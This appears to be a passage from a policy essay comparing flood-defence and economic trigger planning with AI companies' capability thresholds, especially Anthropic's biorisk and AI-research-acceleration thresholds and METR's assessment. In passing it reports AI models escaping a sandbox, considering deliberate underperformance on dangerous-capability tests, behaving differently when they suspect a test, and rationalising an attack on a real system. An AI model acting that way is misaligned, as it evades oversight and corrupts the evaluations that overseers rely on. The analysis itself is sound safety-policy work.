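The Delta Programme had not set numerical triggers when they wrote. Its group of ten experts looked for trends instead, and when they warned that sea level rise might accelerate, the programme ordered more research but did not speed up construction. That may have been the right response to a weak signal. But if the Delta Programme finds it hard to set numerical triggers even with long-term funding and a legal basis, AI companies should expect difficulty too.

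In New Zealand, researchers set numerical triggers for coastal flooding. Their threshold was a ten-year period with five very high tides, of a size that now has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The trigger was a ten-year period with five smaller tides, of a size that now has a 5% chance. Their central estimates for six places were that the trigger period would begin in 2043 and the threshold period 11 years later, in 2054, but they had only medium confidence that the trigger would come first. They had high confidence in an earlier signal, based on still smaller tides and expected in about 2030. A town that needs 20 years to move its people inland would have to start at that signal.

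The New Zealand triggers also worked badly on some other coasts. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, storms add less to the height of the tide, so a small rise in sea level makes extreme tides much more common. The signal, trigger and threshold came close together there, and the early signals were already occurring. AI companies should therefore be careful about copying a trigger from one kind of danger to another, because a test that gives a year's warning of dangerous hacking skills may give none of dangerous biology skills.

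Research on choosing signposts is still fairly new. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* found that earlier work had no criteria for judging signposts before relying on them. It proposed relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The criteria are sensible, but planners will not know for many years how well the signposts that meet them perform.

### Speed and warning time

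The 2024 review recommends adaptive pathways for decisions with decades-long effects, growing impacts, large uncertainties and a risk of lock-in. Much of this also describes frontier AI. Publishing a model's weights, for instance, is at least as hard to reverse as building houses on a flood plain. But planners can set triggers for sea level partly because it rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and nobody is competing to raise it, and most of that is not true of AI.

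The sea in the Thames Estuary has recently been rising by 3.6 mm a year, or 18 mm between five-yearly checks. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Slow change gives planners more time to build and more chances to correct their mistakes. The Environment Agency's schedule allows five checks between publishing its plan in 2012 and deciding on the Barrier in 2040. A company that needs a year to build a safeguard and produces a new model every six months has about two checks.

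An adaptive plan can manage a fast-changing driver if the response is faster. A company can add a monitor or block a category of requests within days or weeks, so it can reasonably wait for a trigger before doing either. But protecting its weights against a foreign intelligence service takes longer.

Recent experience with safeguards that take longer is mixed. When OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it had no lead time left because it had not yet specified the safeguards. Anthropic did better with its ASL-3 safeguards because it started building them long before activating them.

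Anthropic's approach resembles the exception Haasnoot and colleagues make for flood defences with long lead times. If a safeguard takes years to build and its absence could be catastrophic, the company should start building it without waiting for a trigger. The trigger can still determine when the company turns on the safeguard and accepts the inconvenience to users.

Some researchers are already applying methods for planning under deep uncertainty to AI. Mengesha and colleagues use capability-based planning, in which a government builds abilities that would help in many crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. This suits dangers that may give no warning, because a government can train an emergency team or arrange to share information without knowing which model will cause a crisis. But no AI plan has a track record even as long as the Thames plan's short one, since the first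 safety framework dates only from 2023.

### From a measurement to a harm

Engineers may disagree about how high the sea will be in 2080, but they agree that water will come over a flood wall if it rises above it. They also have physical models that connect one part of a river system to another. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that a fall in the Rhine's summer flow could serve as one of the signals for flood protection, because in some climate scenarios summer flows decrease while winter peaks increase. Planners can measure summer flow well, so they can use it to prepare for a change in winter peaks that they can't measure well.

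Nobody has a model like this for biological weapons. An AI system that scores well on a biology test may be able to help someone make a weapon, or it may only be able to repeat what is in textbooks. The harm also depends on who uses the system, what materials they can buy and how quickly a health service would notice an outbreak. Flood planners face a milder form of this difficulty, because a flood does more damage where more people live, but they can count the people who live there.

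Tests of hacking measure the potential for harm much more directly than tests for biological weapons do. A model that breaks into a realistic, well-defended test network has done most of what a criminal would want it to do, though testers still have to allow for defenders who respond during a real attack. A company can therefore rely more on a trigger for hacking. For biological weapons, it should leave a wider margin or use several kinds of evidence.

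### Who measures and who gains from delay

Public bodies measure sea level, and anyone who distrusts the Environment Agency can check tide gauge records. Measuring the sea also doesn't change how much it rises. AI companies test their own unreleased models, decide how much to publish, and have to allow for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

Governments could reduce the first two of these problems. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tested GPT-6 Astra and published findings that were unwelcome to OpenAI. A law could give an institute like this access to every frontier model before release and require it to report whether a model had reached a trigger. The tests would still be less reliable than a tide gauge, but the company would no longer be the only one interpreting the results.

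Rivalry is a more serious difference. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor within weeks, whereas London does not lose business to Rotterdam by closing its flood barrier. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that people often develop pathways from the point of view of a single planner who acts for everyone's good. Real cities have many people with different interests, and the frontier AI industry has no such planner.

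Developers who wanted to build quickly and politicians with short terms gained from delay in climate planning, and they were among the reasons so few pathways were carried out, even where sea-level rise was publicly documented. In an AI company, the people who would have to act on a trigger are often those who would profit from ignoring it. The climate record therefore suggests that a better test will not be enough to make an AI trigger work unless someone also has the power to enforce it.

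### Slowing the driver

An AI company can stop training its next model while it finishes its safeguards, which is a great advantage over flood planners such as the Environment Agency, who cannot stop the sea while they finish a wall.

Suppose a safeguard will take twelve months to build and the company expects a dangerous model in four. A flood planner in this position would have to accept eight months of inadequate protection, but the company can delay the model by eight months. If it is really willing to do this, it can set its trigger later, make more mistakes about lead times, and still avoid the danger. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it paused for two weeks in August 2026.

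A developer also knows when it will start a large training run, whereas a flood planner has no such notice of a change in the sea. The developer can therefore tie its checks to the run, for instance with a review before the run starts and another each time the computing power used has doubled. This is better than a fixed timetable because the developer checks more often when capabilities are likely to be growing faster.

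But each company controls only its own models. If one of four leading companies pauses and the others carry on, the public gains little time, although the company that pauses avoids adding to the danger. A government can slow every developer in its territory, and several governments together could slow most frontier development. No group of flood planners could do the same for sea level, since even a sharp cut in emissions would take decades to affect it much.

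Time inconsistency also makes a promise to pause hard to believe. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt it as the residents of the Hutt Valley, who did not trust a future council to buy their land. The council responded by committing to the purchase immediately. An AI company could likewise pay now for the protections that take longest to build, so that it needs only a short pause, or none, when a model reaches the trigger.

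## Whether a trigger can be written before the capability is understood

A company that has paid early for the protections that take longest to put in place still needs to know when to switch them on. Flood planners can set triggers because engineers understand how water gets over a wall, but AI companies want triggers for abilities that no model has shown yet. Whether they can write such a trigger depends on the part, because some parts require far less understanding of the ability than others.

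### Five requirements

To write a working trigger, someone has to name the dangerous capability, find a measurable sign of it, choose a threshold, detect the sign early enough, and have reason to trust that the sign will mean the same thing later.

Naming the ability takes the least understanding. People worried about AI-assisted biological weapons before any model could help make one, because they only had to know what such weapons do and imagine a machine that gave good advice. But a list of dangers covers only what people have imagined. For example, OpenAI had no test for the persistence that led its long-running model out of a sandbox. People also disagree about which familiar dangers belong on the list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd that Anthropic still left hacking out of its core threats in August 2026.

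To find a measurable sign, testers need a theory of what makes the harm difficult to cause. For biological weapons, that theory depends mostly on knowledge of weapons and laboratories, which experts can gather before the model exists. But experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing a job and struggle to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If it is the main obstacle, a model's written advice will not help a novice much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive.

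To set the cut-off, testers would have to know how much more likely an attack becomes as a score rises, and nobody can collect that data for biological weapons. They would also have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

Whether a trigger detects an ability early enough depends on how fast the ability is growing and how long the response takes. A company can estimate its response time from experience, though the Thames planners misjudged theirs by a factor of two or three. The company can only guess the growth rate of an ability that has barely appeared.

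Relying on the sign to keep its meaning takes the most understanding, because someone has to know why the sign accompanies the danger to foresee when it no longer will. A human scientist who can answer hard virology questions can probably also do the laboratory work, but a model that answers them may only have been trained on text about that work.

### Harm, test scores and computing power

Some triggers describe the harm itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. That threshold will matter in ten years, whatever models look like by then. But nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed it, and people can argue for months about the word "significantly". Anthropic concedes in the same document that it cannot say in much detail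 beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

A trigger can instead be a test score. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and set the cut-off for its ASL-3 safeguards at 2.8 times the score of people who had only the internet. Anyone with the results can check whether a model has reached that cut-off. But testers choose such a cut-off for one year's models and tests, and both change quickly.

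Governments have mostly preferred to base triggers on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as a frontier model above 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, which is a great advantage over any test. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. If algorithms become three times more efficient every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 4 × 10²⁵ next year, and would no longer meet California's definition despite having the same capabilities. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer before answering.

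These triggers are more useful together. A large training run can prompt tests, and a high score on those tests can prompt a closer study of the harm. Anthropic, for example, has a rule of retesting after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

### Claude Opus 4 and the missing proof

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The planning trial shows why it was unsure. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their work. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%.

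The score of 63% was 2.53 times the control group's 25%, which is below the cut-off of 2.8. However, the cut-off corresponds to a score of 70%, and the reported uncertainty on the 63% was 13 points either way, so the result could not show whether the model was really below it. All the participants also made critical errors, which suggests that even the better plans would have failed.

If Anthropic had treated 2.8 as a strict limit, it could have released Opus 4 under its old safeguards. But its policy required it to make the case for safety, and it could not. The trend was also worrying, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model Anthropic had assessed for ASL-3, had reached only 1.53 times the control score. Another gain of the same size would have taken the next model well past the limit.

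Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the safeguards were ready because the company began putting them in place when its most recent model was Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. The safeguards also imposed a fairly small burden. The new filters targeted extended help with weapons, let through single facts that were commonly available, and moderately increased the cost of running the model. Anthropic could loosen them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

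OpenAI made a similar decision two months later when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High for biological and chemical risk. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was how it defined High.

In both cases the written threshold described a dangerous ability, but the company acted when it could no longer rule that ability out. Acting on that basis requires much less understanding of the ability. A tester who doesn't know what score would indicate danger may still be confident that a model which fails simple biology questions is safe. But once models pass all the simple tests, this trigger stays on for every later model and cannot distinguish a slightly worrying model from a very dangerous one.

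### Three measurements of the same kind of help

Anthropic hoped that laboratory work would reduce the uncertainty. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, it saw no sign that Claude helped with basic laboratory tasks, but all of them did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) announced that the company was co-sponsoring a much larger study.

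*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers commonly use the virus in the trial to carry genes into cells. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

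Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month, reports that novices with AI were several times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without it.

| What people had to do | Score or success rate with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
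| Answer biology questions and do coding tasks on a computer | over 17% | about 5% |
| Plan how to acquire a biological weapon (Claude Opus 4) | 63% | 25% |
| Complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The models and participants differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, a company that used computer tasks as its sign would have concluded that AI greatly helps novices, while one that used laboratory work would have seen no benefit. To know which result to believe, a company would need a theory of what makes weapons hard to build, and experts still disagree about that.

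The laboratory result is also weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial would have missed even a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. Participants with AI did progress further through most of the steps, and those who grew cells successfully needed fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

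Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That fits the view that people learn laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. The result may also be partly due to the participants' inexperience with AI, since they had only four hours of training and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

By the time the results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began, Claude Opus 4.6 had replaced Opus 4 as Anthropic's most capable model. The trial is still a useful baseline, and repeating it with newer models would show whether the gap between computer tests and laboratory work is closing.

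### A new definition for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which are harder to develop than known ones. As of February 2026, a model would reach this threshold if it significantly helped a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail what kind of help mattered most. One of its tests involved creative engineering of harmless organisms and had no clear connection to any threshold.

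Anthropic rewrote the definition in May. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists (in the hundreds, by Anthropic's estimate). The damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

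This trigger is better in one respect, because it names a bottleneck that testers can study by giving ordinary biologists the model and seeing whether they match the specialists. It also sets a lower bar for damage. But replacing a specialist is harder for a model than giving significant help, so the change did not simply make the threshold stricter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and capabilities document released with that model, called the change a clarification of what the company had always meant.

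The next frontier model came close to the new threshold. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by pairing each of six biologists with an expert in using AI and giving each pair 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

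Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team and materially improve the team's chances of success, which sounds a lot like the "significant help" in the February definition. The company added filters for advanced biology research to the public version, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold meant to trigger them.

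When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The threshold is easier to test than it was, but it still depends heavily on judgement, because six teams and then five are too few to show whether the advantage had changed. In a separate exercise, two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

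*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model was probably below the novel-weapons threshold. It criticised Anthropic for relying on so few experts and for not asking any third party to check its conclusion about these weapons.

### What a test score can hide

A test saturates when models do so well that it no longer shows differences that matter. On one virology test, which uses questions with images about laboratory problems, human experts score 22.1%. Claude went from below the experts to well above them within a year, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Every recent Claude model beats the experts, so Anthropic now uses the score only to follow the trend. Scores could still rise well above 48%, but nobody knows what 60% or 80% would imply about danger.

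A model can also score well on a test without reliably having the skill the test is named for. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on the creative biology questions, more than four times the 0.14 scored by people with doctorates. But experts who spent two days trying to get dangerous ideas from it found that it could not consistently produce new ones.

Other tests may score a model too low because testers fail to draw out its full abilities. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 noticed that people had two to three hours for a genetic sequence design task, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They estimated that, at market prices, the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A criminal willing to spend more might get more out of the model. Anthropic had also removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, and warned that a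 sophisticated thief with the weights might be able to undo this with further training.

The model may also lower its own score. Anthropic tests for biological risk with versions it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that a refusal won't look like inability. Even so, Anthropic found that this version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small share of the dangerous tasks. The company did not think this changed its conclusions. That may be right when the share is small, but testers can correct for the problem only where they notice it.

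Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, as in Anthropic's accidental attacks on real systems. A letter from US Representative Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account, in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that the environment was not real. Tests of what a model can do and of what it will do are therefore both less reliable when the model is guessing whether its actions have real consequences.

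Underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the trigger then sets off the response late. A company can compensate by setting the cut-off score lower, but how much lower depends on how fast the ability is growing.

### Triggers for exponential growth

The Thames formula subtracts a fixed amount from the threshold because the sea rises by so many millimetres a year. Some measures of AI grow by doubling instead. One example is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which METR tracks. For these, the trigger has to be a fraction of the threshold:

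**trigger level = threshold × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose a company's safeguards take nine months to build and the measure doubles every four months. The measure will double 2.25 times while the company works, so the trigger must be at 2^(−2.25), or 21%, of the threshold. If the measure doubles every two months, the trigger must be at about 4%. The same calculation gives these levels for other cases:

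| Lead time | Doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 59% | 77% |
| 9 months | 4% | 21% | 46% |
| 18 months | 0.2% | 4% | 21% |

If a company underestimates how fast the measure will grow, its safeguards can be late. Suppose it expects the measure to double every four months and sets its trigger at 21% of the threshold. If the measure actually doubles every two months, it will reach the threshold four and a half months after the trigger. The safeguards will be ready four and a half months after that, when the measure is almost five times the threshold.

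Errors in testing also lose the company time. If testers draw out only half of what a model can do, they will record 21% when the true figure is 42%. The loss is one doubling time, which is four months in the slower case. At that rate, by the end of an eight-month study like the laboratory trial, the ability it measured would be only a quarter of the current level.

The capability may also be undetectable at such low levels. If a dangerous model would succeed at some task half the time, a trigger set at 4% of that rate is about 1 success in 50 attempts. Distinguishing that from no success takes hundreds of attempts, which is impractical when each one requires a person in a laboratory. Most test scores also can't keep doubling, because they cannot exceed 100%, so a company needs a measure with no ceiling and some reason to think that danger rises with it. Setting a trigger would be even harder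 for an ability that accelerated AI research, since it could shorten the doubling time while the company was preparing.

Anthropic's sixfold scaling buffer was an early attempt at this kind of margin. In an illustrative calculation elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic assumes that effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic takes to mean 81-fold growth in a year, the buffer would last about five months.

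The buffer only works if testers can predict what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this confidently, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. The buffer was therefore least reliable when it was most needed, during a sudden jump in ability.

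### When unemployment stopped meaning what it had

A trigger can also fail when the measurement is excellent. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. It expected unemployment to take about three years to fall that far.

Unemployment fell below 7% within months. In February 2014, when it was still just above that level, the Bank replaced the single number with a broader assessment of the economy's spare capacity. It did not raise the rate until November 2017.

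The official statistics were sound, and unemployment was a sensible indicator for the Bank to choose. When few people are looking for work, employers usually have to raise wages to attract workers, and inflation follows. But after the financial crisis, each worker produced less than the Bank expected, so firms hired far more people for the same output. Wages grew slowly, and many part-time workers wanted more hours. Unemployment of 7% no longer meant that the economy was running out of spare workers.

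Economists had studied unemployment and inflation for decades, yet the link between them changed within a year of the announcement. AI testers have far less experience with the indicators they use. The Bank's mistake did little damage because it had committed only to reconsider the interest rate when unemployment reached 7%, not to raise it. An automatic increase in 2014 might have hurt a weak recovery.

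### What an imperfect trigger can still do

One argument for writing triggers early is that useful ones have required little understanding of the capability. Anthropic had named a danger, built some tests for it, and set a rule for what to do if the tests could not show that a model was safe. This was enough for it to have safeguards ready for Opus 4, even though it had no agreed theory of how people make biological weapons and no reliable cut-off. Anthropic says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop more accurate filters, and that other companies have adopted similar ones.

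A weak sign can also trigger a modest response. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 without finding that it had crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It proposes that companies keep their highest thresholds as red lines and add lower warning levels for when a model starts to remove particular bottlenecks. One level might cover designing an organism and another producing it. Reaching a level could oblige the company to commission an outside review or begin work on a safeguard that takes a long time to build. If the sign turned out to be misleading, the company would have wasted some money.

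Writing the numbers down also lets people find out when they are wrong. Hong and colleagues recorded that they expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, so everyone can see how badly they and the forecasters they consulted misjudged the difficulty. Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 gave outsiders a definite number to compare with the result of 2.53. A company that promised only to watch the evidence carefully could have described either result as roughly what it expected.

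An imperfect trigger is a poor basis for a long pause or for asking rivals to stop, since they can reasonably dispute what it shows. But waiting until somebody understands the capability may take a very long time. More than a year after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and after several generations of stronger models, its system card for Mythos 5.1 still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for known biological weapons.

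## A test case: the trigger for AI that speeds up AI research

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company had been rewriting this threshold for two years, and METR had just spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing, so the trigger can be traced from its first wording to the day it was met.

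This capability matters for the other triggers too, because faster AI research leaves less time to prepare for dangerous skills in biology or hacking. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same more quickly.

### Six versions in three years

| In force from | What counted | Effect of the change |
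|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that could act and copy itself without human help | First version |
| October 2024 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration | First threshold for AI research itself |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels | Different safeguards for each level |
| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Much harder to meet |
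| April 2026 | Doubled progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect", or AI that could replace its whole research staff | Harder in some ways, but open to forecasts |
| July 2026 | Doubled progress by two standards, with further acceleration likely | Harder to meet |

The 2023 autonomy tests were placeholders. Anthropic later admitted that its staff had replaced the policy's tasks with better ones without updating the policy, which was unclear about whether they had to. The new tasks were meant to test whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI research, because models that could advance it might improve faster than anyone could evaluate them.

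Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) offered a quick way to rule out both levels of that threshold. A model that could not do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks by itself could not automate a researcher's job either. This check stops working once models can do the tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which covered much of what the lower level would have required.

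Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic removed the lower level as part of a rewrite of the whole policy. It rewrote the policy mainly because it no longer wanted to bind itself to safeguards that rivals might not adopt. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the trigger at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It still covered sabotage, under a separate threshold. The change also meant that Anthropic no longer had to argue over what a junior researcher does. But it made the trigger much harder to meet just as Anthropic was running out of ways to show that its models had not met the old one.

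### Doubling progress or doubling productivity

Readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of the people who improve it. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace.

The gap between the two is large. In the policy's illustration, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, and doubling the rate of progress raises that to 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, as usual, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of progress in one.

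Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so working faster does not speed up their results by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If the supply of computing power does not change course, the pace of research then rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Combining this with Anthropic's illustration gives:

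| Researchers' productivity | Pace of research on algorithms | Pace of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times normal | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times normal | 3 times | 2 times |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the productivity needed today is closer to ten times normal, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

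The April clarification therefore mattered a good deal, although Anthropic called it minor. If the threshold had been about productivity, Anthropic might have had to act by the summer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that a reported fourfold gain from one of the company's models meant staff were getting as much done as if they did everything four times as fast. According to the table, even that would not have doubled progress. In July, Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. All of his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

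In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also changed the baseline from the company's pace in 2018–2024 to the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It had to be plausible that automation explained much of the doubling, so a speedup from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. Anthropic could also meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Most importantly, the words "observe or expect" allowed the company to act on a forecast.

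In July, Anthropic kept those words but added a second comparison. Progress now had to be twice what the company would expect without AI and also twice its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company once managed one unit of progress a year. Good ideas have since become scarcer, so without AI it would now expect half a unit, but with AI it still manages one. That satisfies the April comparison, because it is twice what the company would expect without AI, but not the one added in July, because it is no faster than the earlier pace.

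Anthropic justified this sensibly, arguing that if AI is only making up for a slowdown, there is less reason to expect the runaway growth that the threshold is meant to catch. It also tightened the final condition to require that further acceleration seem likely, not just possible. But the new wording took effect on 8 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

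### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which had too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It advised Anthropic to look for leading indicators of acceleration, which appear before the acceleration shows up in finished models.

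Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August used such indicators. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for other reasons, but thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

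The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Less than a factor of 2" was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed what the review calls an early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most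 of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

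The main measurement was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended research.

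METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On METR's central figures, Anthropic had not quite met its own definition. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, and 1.9 is 1.6 times that. The same calculation gives just over 2 at the top of the confidence interval. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's study and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement depends on how much of the speed-up people attribute to AI, and the public evidence is weakest on that question.

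Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason makes sense when the danger is faster AI progress, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

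### Late proof or early forecast

Anthropic's filings show that its position changed in 15 days. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it conceded that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, though it was still assessing the data and working out the implications. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

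The day before the determination, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and judged that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The card and the determination are compatible because the card assesses one model, while the determination concerns how soon Anthropic expects one model to follow another. The February wording concerned what a single model could do, so under that wording the card might have settled, for the time being, whether the threshold had been met.

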